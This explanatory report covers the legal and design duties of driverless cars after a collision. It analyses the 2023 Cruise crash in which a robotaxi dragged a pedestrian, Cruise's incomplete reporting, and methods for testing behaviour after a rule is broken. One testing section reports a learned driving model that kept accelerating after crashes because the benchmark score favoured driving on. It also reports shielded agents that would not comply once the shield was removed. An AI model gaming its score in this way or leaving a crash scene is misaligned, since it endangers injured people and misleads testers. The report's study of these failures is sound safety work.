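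Every notice has to reach the DMV, so the department can count them, but its memo doesn't commit it to publishing a total. Parking tickets are a poor substitute for that total because they are city fines for where a car stopped, and don't show how it drove or what it did after a collision. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) gives 589 tickets in San Francisco for 2024, 4,178 for 2025 and 4,131 for 2026 up to 19 July. The weekly rate rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026, while Waymo's service was growing.

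### First aid when nobody is in the car

None of these reassignments puts someone at the scene who can press on a wound. A remote operator can call an ambulance as quickly as a driver could, perhaps quicker, but severe bleeding or a stopped heart can kill before it arrives. A passer-by may help on a busy street, but there may be no one to help on an empty road at 3 a.m.

The size of this gap depends on local law. Section 170 never required British drivers to give first aid, so in Britain a driverless car removes a likely helper but no duty under that section. In California, part of the legal duty is lost, because help can still be arranged but there is no driver to give it by hand. In Germany, the driver's duty is lost, but as Gib Acht im Verkehr points out, section 323c of the criminal code obliges everyone to help at an accident, including people who had nothing to do with it. A robotaxi's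 passenger would therefore have a duty to help if they reasonably could. A remote supervisor who was watching would presumably have the same duty, but could help only by means such as calling for help or talking to people at the scene.

Designers can enable a driverless car to provide some help to injured people. Cars in Germany must carry a first-aid kit, and a remote operator could unlock the door, tell a bystander where the kit is and talk them through using it. The car could also take an injured person to hospital if someone lifted them in. According to the Bavarian ministry, German law lets a driver leave the scene at once to do this, and section 20003 counts transport as assistance. A statute like Georgia's, which treats the duty as met if the vehicle stays, gives a company a reason to refuse transport. An exception for medical transport would remove that reason, provided that a person,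 not the car, decides when it applies.

### Whether a company's report can replace a driver's presence

There is a strong case for accepting a report as a means of identification. Hit-and-run laws exist largely because drivers flee to avoid being identified, and a fleet vehicle is easy to trace because it has a known owner, a number plate and a stored record of its route. Its record is also likely to be more complete than a shaken driver's memory. A prompt report by the company would probably fulfil the duties to give details and notify the police better than drivers do now.

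But the company is reporting on itself. It holds the recordings, chooses what to put in the report and has a financial interest in how the crash is described. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false federal report about its San Francisco crash. A human driver may lie too, but other people at the scene can contradict them on the spot. An injured pedestrian who has never seen the company's report has no way to dispute it. Under the federal order, a company may also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative of the crash out of the public version as confidential business information.

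Companies can also fail to report a crash at all. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 amendment for not dealing with underreporting. Its sharpest criticism was about driver-assistance systems, whose crashes no longer have to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away. That change doesn't affect driverless cars, and a fleet operator that monitors its vehicles has less excuse for missing a crash. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) supported keeping the reports mandatory.

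A regulatory report and a driver's presence serve different people. A report that arrives on the fifth day can help NHTSA find a defect that affects thousands of cars, but it is too late to help an injured person who needs an ambulance in minutes and an insurer's name that afternoon. A legislature that accepts a report in place of a driver who stays at the scene should therefore specify which report, who must receive it and how soon, and should make medical help a separate condition, as North Carolina did. It should also require the company to preserve its recordings and give the injured person access to them, because there is no driver to question.

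## Stopping, moving or clearing the road after a crash

The law requires a driver to stop after a collision, but not always to leave the car where it came to rest. A human driver can get out and look under the car before deciding whether to leave it there, pull over or make room for an ambulance. An automated car has to decide from sensor data, and a wrong decision can injure someone. The car may drag a person lying underneath it if it moves, or block a fire engine if it stays.

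### What counts as a minimal risk condition

J3016, a vocabulary standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle stops.

Cruise, a robotaxi company of which General Motors owned about 79%, let the place depend on how well the car could still drive. The engineering firm Exponent reproduces the scheme in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. With minor faults, the car could finish its trip or its shift. More serious faults led to a stop:

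| What the car has lost | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| Some driving performance | At a safe place beside the road |
| Part of its main driving system | Gradually, after steering out of places such as intersections |
| All of its main driving system | Quickly, in its own lane |

In all three cases, the car then shifts into park and switches on its hazard lights. The scheme ranks what the car can still do, but leaves out whether anyone is under it.

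UN rules are also becoming broader. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, originally required the car to slow down in its lane with its hazard lights on if the driver didn't take over. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. They take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026).

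There are two texts, a regulation for approving vehicles and a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the first as covering passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) gives the regulation's number as 185 and notes late changes to its fallback requirements, which govern what a vehicle does when it can't drive normally. According to *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), the second requires manufacturers to document a safety case, test the system virtually, on tracks and on roads, and monitor vehicles after deployment.

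Draft guidance on both texts, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), distinguishes normal, critical and failure situations. A crash can be critical without involving a failure. Exponent, for example, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to Cruise's worst crash. A manufacturer that planned a minimal risk condition only for failures would have no response ready for such a crash, so the safety case should cover collisions separately.

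### From an impact to a response

Cruise did have separate rules for collisions. Exponent describes the main steps:

1. The software combines several streams of sensor data and records a collision when they exceed a threshold.
2. It sorts the other party into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users. Anything it can't identify goes into the second group.
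3. It estimates whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, using the positions of the objects it was tracking just before.
4. It estimates how likely an injury is and selects a stopping manoeuvre.

After a crash, the car could make an emergency stop and stay where it is, or make an "outermost lane stop", for which it looks for a place away from traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the company's cars pulled over in many cases and remained stationary in others. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped bumper, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash.

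The second step is cautious because it treats an unidentified object as a person. The third step has no similar safeguard, so if the tracking is wrong, the software can mistake a frontal impact for a side impact and select a milder response. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Cruise heavily redacted the published version of Exponent's analysis. Outsiders therefore can't check which other collisions would have made the car pull over.

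### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman entered a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets against a red light. She crossed the lane of an approaching driverless Cruise car and paused in the next lane. A Nissan hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. Times are relative to the moment when the Cruise car hit her.

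| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h (21.7 mph) without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car, at 31 km/h (19.1 mph), begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h (18.6 mph) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again and later reaches 12 km/h (7.7 mph) |
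| 3.8 s | Its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, about 6 m (20 ft) beyond its first stop |

The 6 m doesn't include the distance between the impact and the first stop. Braking steadily from 30 km/h to a standstill in 1.78 s takes about 7 m, so the car travelled roughly 13 m after hitting her.

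Exponent calculated that the car needed to start braking at least 0.78 s before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian at all. By that figure, reacting within 2.1 s of the Nissan's collision with her would have been soon enough. But Exponent concluded that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably wouldn't have avoided her either. The car's software had predicted the paths of both the Nissan and the pedestrian, but its planner didn't account for a possible collision between them. Critics found a similar gap in RSS.

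The dragging was much easier to avoid. Just before the impact, the laser distance sensors (lidar) used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position. On this account, the car might have stayed still if the software had classified the impact correctly or the map had been right.

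The software could have kept the car moving for up to 100 feet (30 m) to look for a place to stop, according to remarks that the law firm Quinn Emanuel attributes to Cruise's chief executive. The collision rules had started this movement, but the procedure for vehicle failures ended it sooner because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

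A remote operator could not have intervened in time. In notes covering Quinn Emanuel's full timeline, Luu quotes a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car moved before remote assistance connected. According to the same timeline, firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the woman at 9:40 p.m.

### The norm that was missing

The pull-over rule was a sensible duty with the wrong trigger. Simplified, Cruise's rules worked like this:

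- sideImpact ⇒ [O] outermostLaneStop
- frontImpact, vulnerableRoadUser ⇒ [O] stayStopped

With these rules, one classification error replaces a duty to stay with a duty to move. More accurate classification would make that error rarer, but the car also needs a general ban on moving after contact, which applies wherever the impact was:

- m1: contact ⇒ [F] move
- m2: contact, clearUnderneath, clearAround ⇒ [P] move
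- m2 ≫ m1

The atoms in m2 are true only when there is positive evidence for them, as with roadClear in the rule for crossing the solid line. Losing track of a person does not make clearUnderneath true, so the ban on moving stays in force. The San Francisco car would therefore have stayed at its first stop, even though it wrongly detected a side impact and had a faulty map.

As with the duty to stop, the trigger is the contact itself, whoever was at fault.

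Establishing clearUnderneath is difficult because most sensors on a car face outwards. But the Cruise car had evidence that the space underneath was not clear. The anti-lock brakes reacted more than 1.5 s before the first stop. A left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected her legs without classifying or tracking them. Hard braking alone can trigger anti-lock brakes, but if they activate after a recorded contact, that should count as a reason to suspect that something is under a wheel. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

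Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 driverless systems in November 2023. It reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash, but did not say whether the update changed the car's default response to a crash or only improved how the software classifies crashes. The difference matters because a better classifier can still make mistakes.

Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case". Cruise estimated that a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would have one to ten such collisions a year.

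### What Cruise left out of its reports

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved again after stopping. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day.

In those briefings, employees played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then waited for questions instead of raising it themselves. Connection problems prevented NHTSA from seeing the dragging. Cruise's communications staff also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior members of the team knew by then that it had moved afterward.

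Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon and then filed its one-day report. The form required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash, but the report left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote it didn't know about the second movement. Cruise's ten-day report said there were no updates. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the federal scheme on 3 November, a month after the crash.

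The company met the reparational norm's deadline but used the wrong discharge condition, because it treated the duty as complete once somebody had filed a form. A better condition would be "a report that covers every movement of the vehicle from first contact to final rest". Software could fill in much of that from the car's log, so the report wouldn't depend on what a paralegal had heard. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety officer or a senior engineer approve each report.

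The consequences came from four authorities:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023.
- The state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, imposed a penalty of $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) explains the sum as $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, as a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission shows.
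- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. It also required Cruise to report known traffic violations every 90 days, including those for which nobody had issued a citation.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024. Under the three-year agreement described in U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they can still pursue the charge if Cruise doesn't meet its terms.

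The three payments total $2,112,500. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

The record is clearer about the omission than about whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish such an intent. It relied on company documents and interviews with Cruise's staff and contractors, but didn't interview regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Although this admission was part of a deal to avoid prosecution, it is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding.

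### When staying still breaks a rule

A car that stops and stays where it is after a crash can also break the law, so the Cruise case does not show that a car should always do this. German law, for example, requires drivers to pull aside after minor damage. Drivers generally also have to make way for emergency vehicles, which a car stopped across a narrow street fails to do. That car may meet the definition of a minimal risk condition even while it blocks a fire engine, because the definition concerns the risk of a crash and not the needs of people further down the street.

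In July 2026, the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and planned to meet developers by the end of the month to discuss solutions.

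The letter gave no specific incidents or company names, so it is evidence of the agency's judgement, not of how often this happens. Local media had reported one case in Dallas in late May, when a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Many of these vehicles had not been in a crash, but a car that has just crashed can also obstruct emergency crews, who are more likely to be heading to the place where it stopped.

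EMS1 links Texas's new requirement for emergency response plans to incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a rule that penalises companies if the blockage lasts more than 30 minutes.

A plan can help before anyone is in danger if it gives crews a number to call and a way to move the car. California's penalty gives companies a reason to make such plans work, but its 30-minute threshold is far too long to use as the car's own deadline. In the San Francisco crash, the first responders arrived between four and nine minutes after the collision. A car could delay a crew throughout the crew's approach, move after 20 minutes and still stay below the threshold. Designers should set one deadline for the company to answer the crew, such as 30 seconds, and another for moving the car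 once somebody has confirmed that it is safe to move.

The duty to make way then needs its own rule and ranking:

- m3: crewNeedsPassage, clearUnderneath, clearAround ⇒ [O] move
- m3 ≫ m1

Without the two "clear" conditions, a car that moves in response to an ambulance siren could drive over the injured person. The same conditions should apply to any command for a whole fleet to leave an area.

### A decision table for the stopped car

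The table below lists what a car should do after a crash or suspected crash. The car uses the first row that applies. In every case, it also switches on its hazard lights and connects to a remote operator, who calls the emergency services if anyone may be hurt.

| Situation | What the car does | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|
| A person is under the car or close enough for it to hit | Stays still. Moves only if rescuers at the scene direct it to | Moving |
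| Contact is uncertain, or the space underneath is | Stays still until the operator has checked the cameras and, if they can't show enough, someone at the scene has looked | Moving |
| The car is on fire, and nobody is underneath | Stays still, unlocks its doors and tells passengers to get out | Moving |
| A fire nearby or oncoming traffic threatens the car, and the space under and around it is clear | Moves the shortest distance out of danger, then stops | Staying |
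| An emergency crew needs passage, and the space under and around the car is clear | Moves aside at walking pace, following the crew's directions | Staying |

The order of the rows follows from comparing the harm on each side. Suppose an operator needs one minute to check whether anyone is under the car. Let a minute of blocking an ordinary lane cost 1 unit and dragging a person cost 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison works. Waiting for the check is worthwhile if the probability that someone is underneath is greater than the cost of waiting divided by 100,000:

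| While the car waits | Cost of one minute | Wait if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks ordinary traffic | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| It delays an ambulance | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| It faces a 10% chance of a second crash as harmful as dragging someone | 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

After a suspected collision on a quiet street, even a very small chance that someone is under the car justifies waiting a minute. The same chance may not justify the wait if an ambulance is behind the car. But when a car has just run over a person, the chance that someone is underneath is well above every threshold in the table, so neither the ambulance nor the risk of a second crash justifies moving the car without checking under it first.

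The rule in the second row could make cars stop too often, because potholes also cause jolts, and stopping on a fast road may cause a crash. If the cameras had a clear view of the road before the jolt and show a pothole behind the car afterwards, the software has positive evidence that the car hit nobody, and the car can drive on. If the software had lost track of a pedestrian a second before the jolt, as the Cruise car's had, the car should stop.

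The hardest combination is a person trapped under a car that is on fire or in the path of traffic. Under the first row, the car stays still even then, and the person could die as a result. The alternative is for software to drive the car off somebody it can't see, without knowing which direction would do less harm. Bystanders or rescuers can see how the person is lying, so the operator should ask them and move the car only on their advice. If nobody is there, the operator can sound the horn and use the lights to warn approaching traffic.

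In the earlier example, a cyclist rides into the back of the automated car while it waits behind the delivery van. If the cyclist falls close to the rear wheels, the first row applies and the car stays. A passer-by then helps the cyclist to the pavement and tells the operator over the car's speaker that nobody else is near the car. If a fire engine needs to get past, the last row applies, and the car should move as the crew directs, even over the solid line. If no crew needs the space, the car can stay where it is, because moving it would only spare other drivers a short delay.

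## Testing behaviour after a violation

A test that ended at the moment of impact would have recorded the San Francisco crash as a single collision and missed the dragging. To find out whether a vehicle or robot meets its duties after a violation, a tester has to begin where most tests end:

1. Put the system into a state that violates the primary norm.
2. Check that its software triggers the right reparational norm.
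3. Measure the time to discharge.
4. Run the system in lawful states too, and count how often it triggers the duty by mistake.

### Tests that stop at the first violation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 14 kinds of simulated situation. In most of these, they graded how cautious the system was before and after another road user got in its way. This partly tests behaviour after a violation, because some of those road users were breaking a rule, for example by straying into the car's lane. The tests also showed that the system overreacted in 81% of the cut-in tests.

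A test that ends in a collision is recorded as a collision instead of being given a grade. When a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed away from a crosswalk, 79% of the tests ended in a collision. The results don't show whether the car then stayed where it was or drove on.

Safety ratings for ordinary cars cover some behaviour after a crash. Euro NCAP's *Post Crash* (2026), a protocol from the European car-rating programme, awards 20 of its 100 points for an automatic emergency call and 5 for hazard lights and braking that prevents further collisions. The rest are for rescue information and getting people out of the car. The scoring list has no item for whether a driverless car should move after the crash.

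A test that continues after a crash can still reward the wrong behaviour. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a driving model for the CARLA simulator that was trained only on successful drives. It scored 92.4 out of 100 on a common benchmark, a record for learned planners at the time, yet after a collision it often kept accelerating and hit something else. The simulator's score can favour this, because a car that gets clear of the crash may finish its route, while a car that waits may get a "vehicle blocked" infraction that ends the run. A company that tuned its cars to this score could teach them to leave the scene of a crash.

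### Starting in the violating state

Waiting for a system to break a rule by chance is slow. A shield may also prevent any violations during the test, so a record without violations can be misleading. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents in 24 random grid worlds, behind a shield that blocked forbidden moves. When the agents learned only to maximise reward, they committed no violations, but the probability that they would comply without the shield fell below 0.2 on average.

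A simulator can start the car in the wrong position. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes 30 starting states, with the car 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane centre and pointing straight ahead or turned by 15° or 30° either way. The car passes if, within 5 s and without a collision, it gets to within 0.5 m of the centre and 5° of the lane's direction and stays there for 1 s. The protocol is only a proposal so far, and the driving model it was written for had never driven among other traffic.

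For the solid-line rule, a tester should add oncoming cars and run each scene with and without a stopped van. When the van is there and the road is clear, the car is allowed to be over the line, so its duty to return should begin only in the version without the van.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found this kind of fault in four scenes they set up so that oncoming traffic should have stopped the car from passing an obstacle. They rotated the car by hand as if it had begun to pull out, and at about 10° to 15° its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The model had learned from an expert program that pulled out only when the road was clear, so it treated the car's angle as a sign that the road was clear. Such a car would handle the lapsed pass beside the van badly, and a test that always started it straight in its lane could easily miss the fault.

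The starting state is harder to control with a physical vehicle. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) put a 1:10-scale car into skids by replaying recorded commands. In the hardest of three cases, the median angle between where the car pointed and where it was going was 28°, but the middle half of the runs ranged from 25° to 34°. Because the runs varied this much, they repeated each case about 30 times per controller.

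The second step is to check that the right duty has begun. The tester can read the software's log, or choose a scene in which the duty conflicts with the car's task, such as one where the car must drop back behind a slow lorry. Watching an ordinary overtake is not enough, because the car returns to its lane with or without a duty to do so.

### Measuring time to discharge

An average recovery time can make a worse system look better. In simulation, Ilie and colleagues started their car in 294 different skids and compared several controllers, including a standard path tracker, a policy trained only to recover, and a policy trained first to race and then to recover. The path tracker recovered from 38 of the skids, called the "easier skids" here.

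| Controller | Recovered, of 294 | Average time | Recovered, of 38 easier skids | Average time, easier skids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracker | 38 | 0.79 s | 38 | 0.79 s |
| Recovery training only | 94 | 0.45 s | 36 | 0.35 s |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 0.74 s | 37 | 0.35 s |

The policy trained only to recover and the one that raced first recover equally fast from the easier skids. The recovery-only policy has a much shorter average recovery time overall, but that average leaves out failed runs, and the policy that raced first recovered from more of the difficult skids, which take longer.

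When a system never recovers, Chen and colleagues count the time left until the recording ends as its recovery time. This is better than dropping the run, but the result depends on how long the recording continues. A car that never returns to its lane gets a recovery time of 10 s if 10 s of recording remain, and 60 s if 60 s remain. For a duty with a deadline, the most useful figure is the share of all runs that met the deadline.

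Tests should time the car's response from the violation, not from when the car detects it, or slow perception would not count against the car. The criterion for having met a duty also has to fit that duty. Ilie and colleagues count a car as recovered when it is stable and its centre is within half a lane's width of the intended path. That is reasonable for regaining control after a skid, but not for returning to the lane, because half the car could still be outside it.

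### A robot arm and a forbidden cell

Waldner and colleagues come closest to carrying out all four steps. In their experiment, which uses DDL rules, a robot arm has to move a 9 cm wide cube across an area of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube must reach the cell diametrically opposite its starting cell without entering the forbidden centre. Each type of agent made 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of the eight possible routes.

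The robot locates the cube with a camera. A learned model predicts the result of each possible push, and other trained software estimates the cube's position from that prediction. The robot plans up to three pushes ahead, makes the first one and plans again.

A coloured sign changes the rules during the run. When it is yellow, the robot must first take the cube to a yellow check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

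The rule-following agent, which discards pushes it predicts to be illegal, kept the whole cube out of illegal cells in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times the rate for an agent that ignored the rules. But it reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the other agent, mainly because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the rule-following agent.

Most of the remaining violations came from perception errors. An agent with the same rules and planner complied in 93% of runs when it was given the cube's true position. A cube in the middle of its cell has only about 2 cm to spare on each side, and the average prediction error was 3.1 cm. The safety margin, which treated the cube as 4 cm larger on each side, raised compliance to 88.7%, and the agent also reached its goal more often. Such a margin can't prevent every violation, because one prediction in a hundred was off by 19 cm or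 more, which is wider than a cell.

### How often the exit duty worked

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the rules at the third step of each run. They turned the sign white and added a duty to return the cube to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, a green sign had permitted it to be there, so it lost its permission while in the centre, as the car did when it was halfway past the van.

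The ban on the centre already included an exit duty, which sends the cube to the nearest legal cell. By the next step, the cube was in a legal cell in 114 of the 152 runs (75%). It got back to its starting cell in 329 of all 400 runs, so the sudden change seldom left it stuck.

This is good evidence that a robot can recover after a rule change puts it in violation, but weaker evidence for the exit duty. The starting cell is never the centre, so the new duty alone would have led the robot to move the cube out. A comparison without the exit duty would show how much it added. "By the next step" also overstates the speed, because the planner took 12.5 s to work out each push, although the legal reasoning took only 0.017 s.

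### False alarms and missed violations

A separate rule-by-rule audit of the robot's log compared each triggered duty with the cube's true position. For the rule-following agent, the exit duty was triggered 129 times. The cube was in the centre in 61 of those cases. In the other 68, or 53%, the software had misjudged the cube's position, so the robot had to correct a violation that had not happened. For an agent that treated violations as a penalty to weigh against progress, 57 of 141 exit duties were false alarms.

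False alarms can also inflate the success rate. The audit counts the exit duty as fulfilled in 113 of the 129 cases, or 88%. But in a false alarm the cube was never in the centre, so it may be counted as having left. If all 68 false alarms were counted this way, the robot fulfilled only 45 of the 61 real duties, or 74%.

Missed violations are usually more dangerous. The audit does not list them, but there were probably some. The cube was actually in the centre at 75 decisions while the ban was in force, but the software correctly triggered the exit duty only 61 times.

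The robot broke its rules often. False alarms will make up a larger share of all triggers in a car that rarely breaks rules, even if its perception is equally good. Suppose a car checks its position ten times a second and spends 3 s of each hour over the line without permission, which is 30 checks out of 36,000. If the software wrongly reports a crossing in 0.1% of the other checks, it makes 36 false reports an hour and at most 30 correct ones. Requiring three reports in a row would remove many of the false reports but delay the response by 0.2 s.

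The tester should report both the number of false triggers per hour of lawful driving and the share of real violations that triggered the duty. The acceptable rate of false triggers depends on what the duty requires. A slight correction within the lane does little harm, but an unnecessary stop on a fast road could cause a crash.

### Whether the centre or the whole cube counts

Waldner and colleagues also scored the same runs in four ways for the centre-cell rule alone. They counted either the cube's centre or its whole footprint, over either the entire path or only the moments when the cube was at rest. The table shows how often each agent complied.

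| Agent | Centre, entire path | Footprint, entire path | Centre, at rest | Footprint, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 13.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Weighs a penalty | 55.7% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% |
| Follows the rules | 94.8% | 65.5% | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The rule-following agent's compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8% depending on the measure, even though its behaviour is the same. It complied 5.8 times as often as the agent that ignored the rules by the strictest measure, and 2.8 times as often by the most lenient. The three agents rank in the same order by every measure, so a comparison between systems is more reliable than any single rate.

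A compliance rate means little without a definition of compliance, which the tester should settle before seeing the results. For a car, the strictest definition covers the whole body along the entire path. A test that recorded the car's position only once a second could miss a brief boundary crossing.

### Model checking a duty after a violation

Model checking is a mathematical method that covers every possible run of a model, whereas simulation covers only some. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply model checking to a drone that carries hazardous biological material across a small grid in high wind. Each move has a 70% chance of going in the intended direction; otherwise, the drone slips in one of the other three.

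The drone's primary duty is to reach a checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground, its reparational duty is to return to its starting square on the following move with a probability of at least 0.6.

This second duty is conditional, so it holds automatically in any run in which the drone doesn't slip north. They therefore force the violation:

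1. Software computes the policy that earns the drone the most reward.
2. It deletes from the model every action that this policy would not take.
3. The researchers move the drone north, into the violating state.
4. A model checker calculates the probability that the drone's next move takes it back to the start, and compares this with 0.6.

More generally, a designer can list the states that would follow a violation and repeat the check from each of them.

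The method can handle fairly large models. In a separate test on a simulated cart balancing a pole, the model had 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions, and checking an obligation took about 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor. However, none of the obligations the paper lists for that test depended on a violation.

A car's model would also need to record the violation. The drone's policy depends only on its current square, so earlier events can't change what it does there. Suppose a car's model has 50,000 states. Recording whether the car has permission to be over the line, and adding a clock that counts tenths of a second up to 3 s, would raise the number to about 3.1 million.

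As in the analysis of RSS, the obligations here follow from values that designers assign, in this case the rewards. The check therefore shows whether the rewards would lead the drone back, but not whether any law requires it to return. For a car, the designer has to take the duty from the traffic code and then check that the policy fulfils it. Even then, the result applies only to the model, and it could be wrong if the wind is stronger than modelled.

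### Repairing the fault with FixDrive

When a test reveals a violation, engineers also want to prevent it from happening again. FixDrive, the repair tool from Sun and colleagues, identifies the time of the violation as the first moment when robustness falls to zero or below. It sends GPT-4 Turbo the broken rule and pictures of that moment and the near miss before it. The model then writes a driving rule with a trigger, actions and, if needed, an event that ends it.

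Sun and colleagues tried this on eight simulated scenarios in which Apollo, Baidu's driving system, usually or always broke a rule. They generated 20 repairs for each scenario.

| What Apollo did | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|
| Failed to give way after entering a junction on green, and crashed | 30% |
| Turned left at a stop sign without giving way, and crashed | 50% |
| Entered a junction on a yellow light | 45% |
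| Entered a junction on a red light | 100% |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% |
| Drove too fast in fog or rain | 100% |
| Mishandled a jammed junction | 50% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 15% |

The average success rate is 51%, and the lowest is for the scenario most like the van. At a 15% success rate, an engineer would need about seven attempts on average, which would cost roughly $0.50 in total at $0.08 each. The engineer must also test each repair in simulation to find one that works.

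The repairs did not make ordinary driving worse. With all 22 new rules in place, Apollo completed 253 of 269 standard scenarios, up from 244, and the number of accidents fell from nine to eight. But the results on the eight test scenarios probably overstate how well the method works, because Sun and colleagues tried seven thresholds for a near miss and chose the only one that worked in all eight.

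FixDrive's analysis ends at the first violation, so it can't find faults in what the car does next. For the rule against collisions, the score is the distance to the nearest object minus 0.1 m. That distance can't fall below zero, so every collision scores −0.1, whether the car then stays still or drives away. An engineer could write a reparational norm in the same rule format, with the violation triggering the rule and the discharge of the duty ending it. Testing it would require a recording that continues after the violation.

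### A checklist for an assessor

The drafts of the UN's new rules on automated driving relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor may have to ask a manufacturer for evidence about behaviour after a violation, because no prescribed test will provide it.

| Check | Failure that makes it necessary |
|---|---|
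| Does the test continue after the first violation or collision, and does its score discourage driving away? | A model with a record score kept accelerating after crashes. |
| Do some simulated runs start in the violating state with any shield switched off? | Agents with a clean record behind a shield were unlikely to comply without it. |
| Does a lawful manoeuvre become unlawful halfway through some runs? | A car turned 10° to 15° to pass an obstacle planned to drive on into oncoming traffic. |
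| Does the tester know the true position, independently of the system's own perception? | 68 of the robot arm's 129 exit duties were false alarms. |
| Does the report separate real violations, missed violations and false alarms? | An 88% success rate for the exit duty may have been 74% for real violations. |
| Do failed runs count in the results for time to discharge? | A controller with a faster average recovered from fewer skids. |
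| Did the tester define violation and discharge before the test? | The same robot runs were 65.5% or 97.8% compliant, depending on the definition. |
| After a repair, did engineers test the later duty as well as the original rule? | FixDrive's collision score was the same whatever the car did after the impact. |
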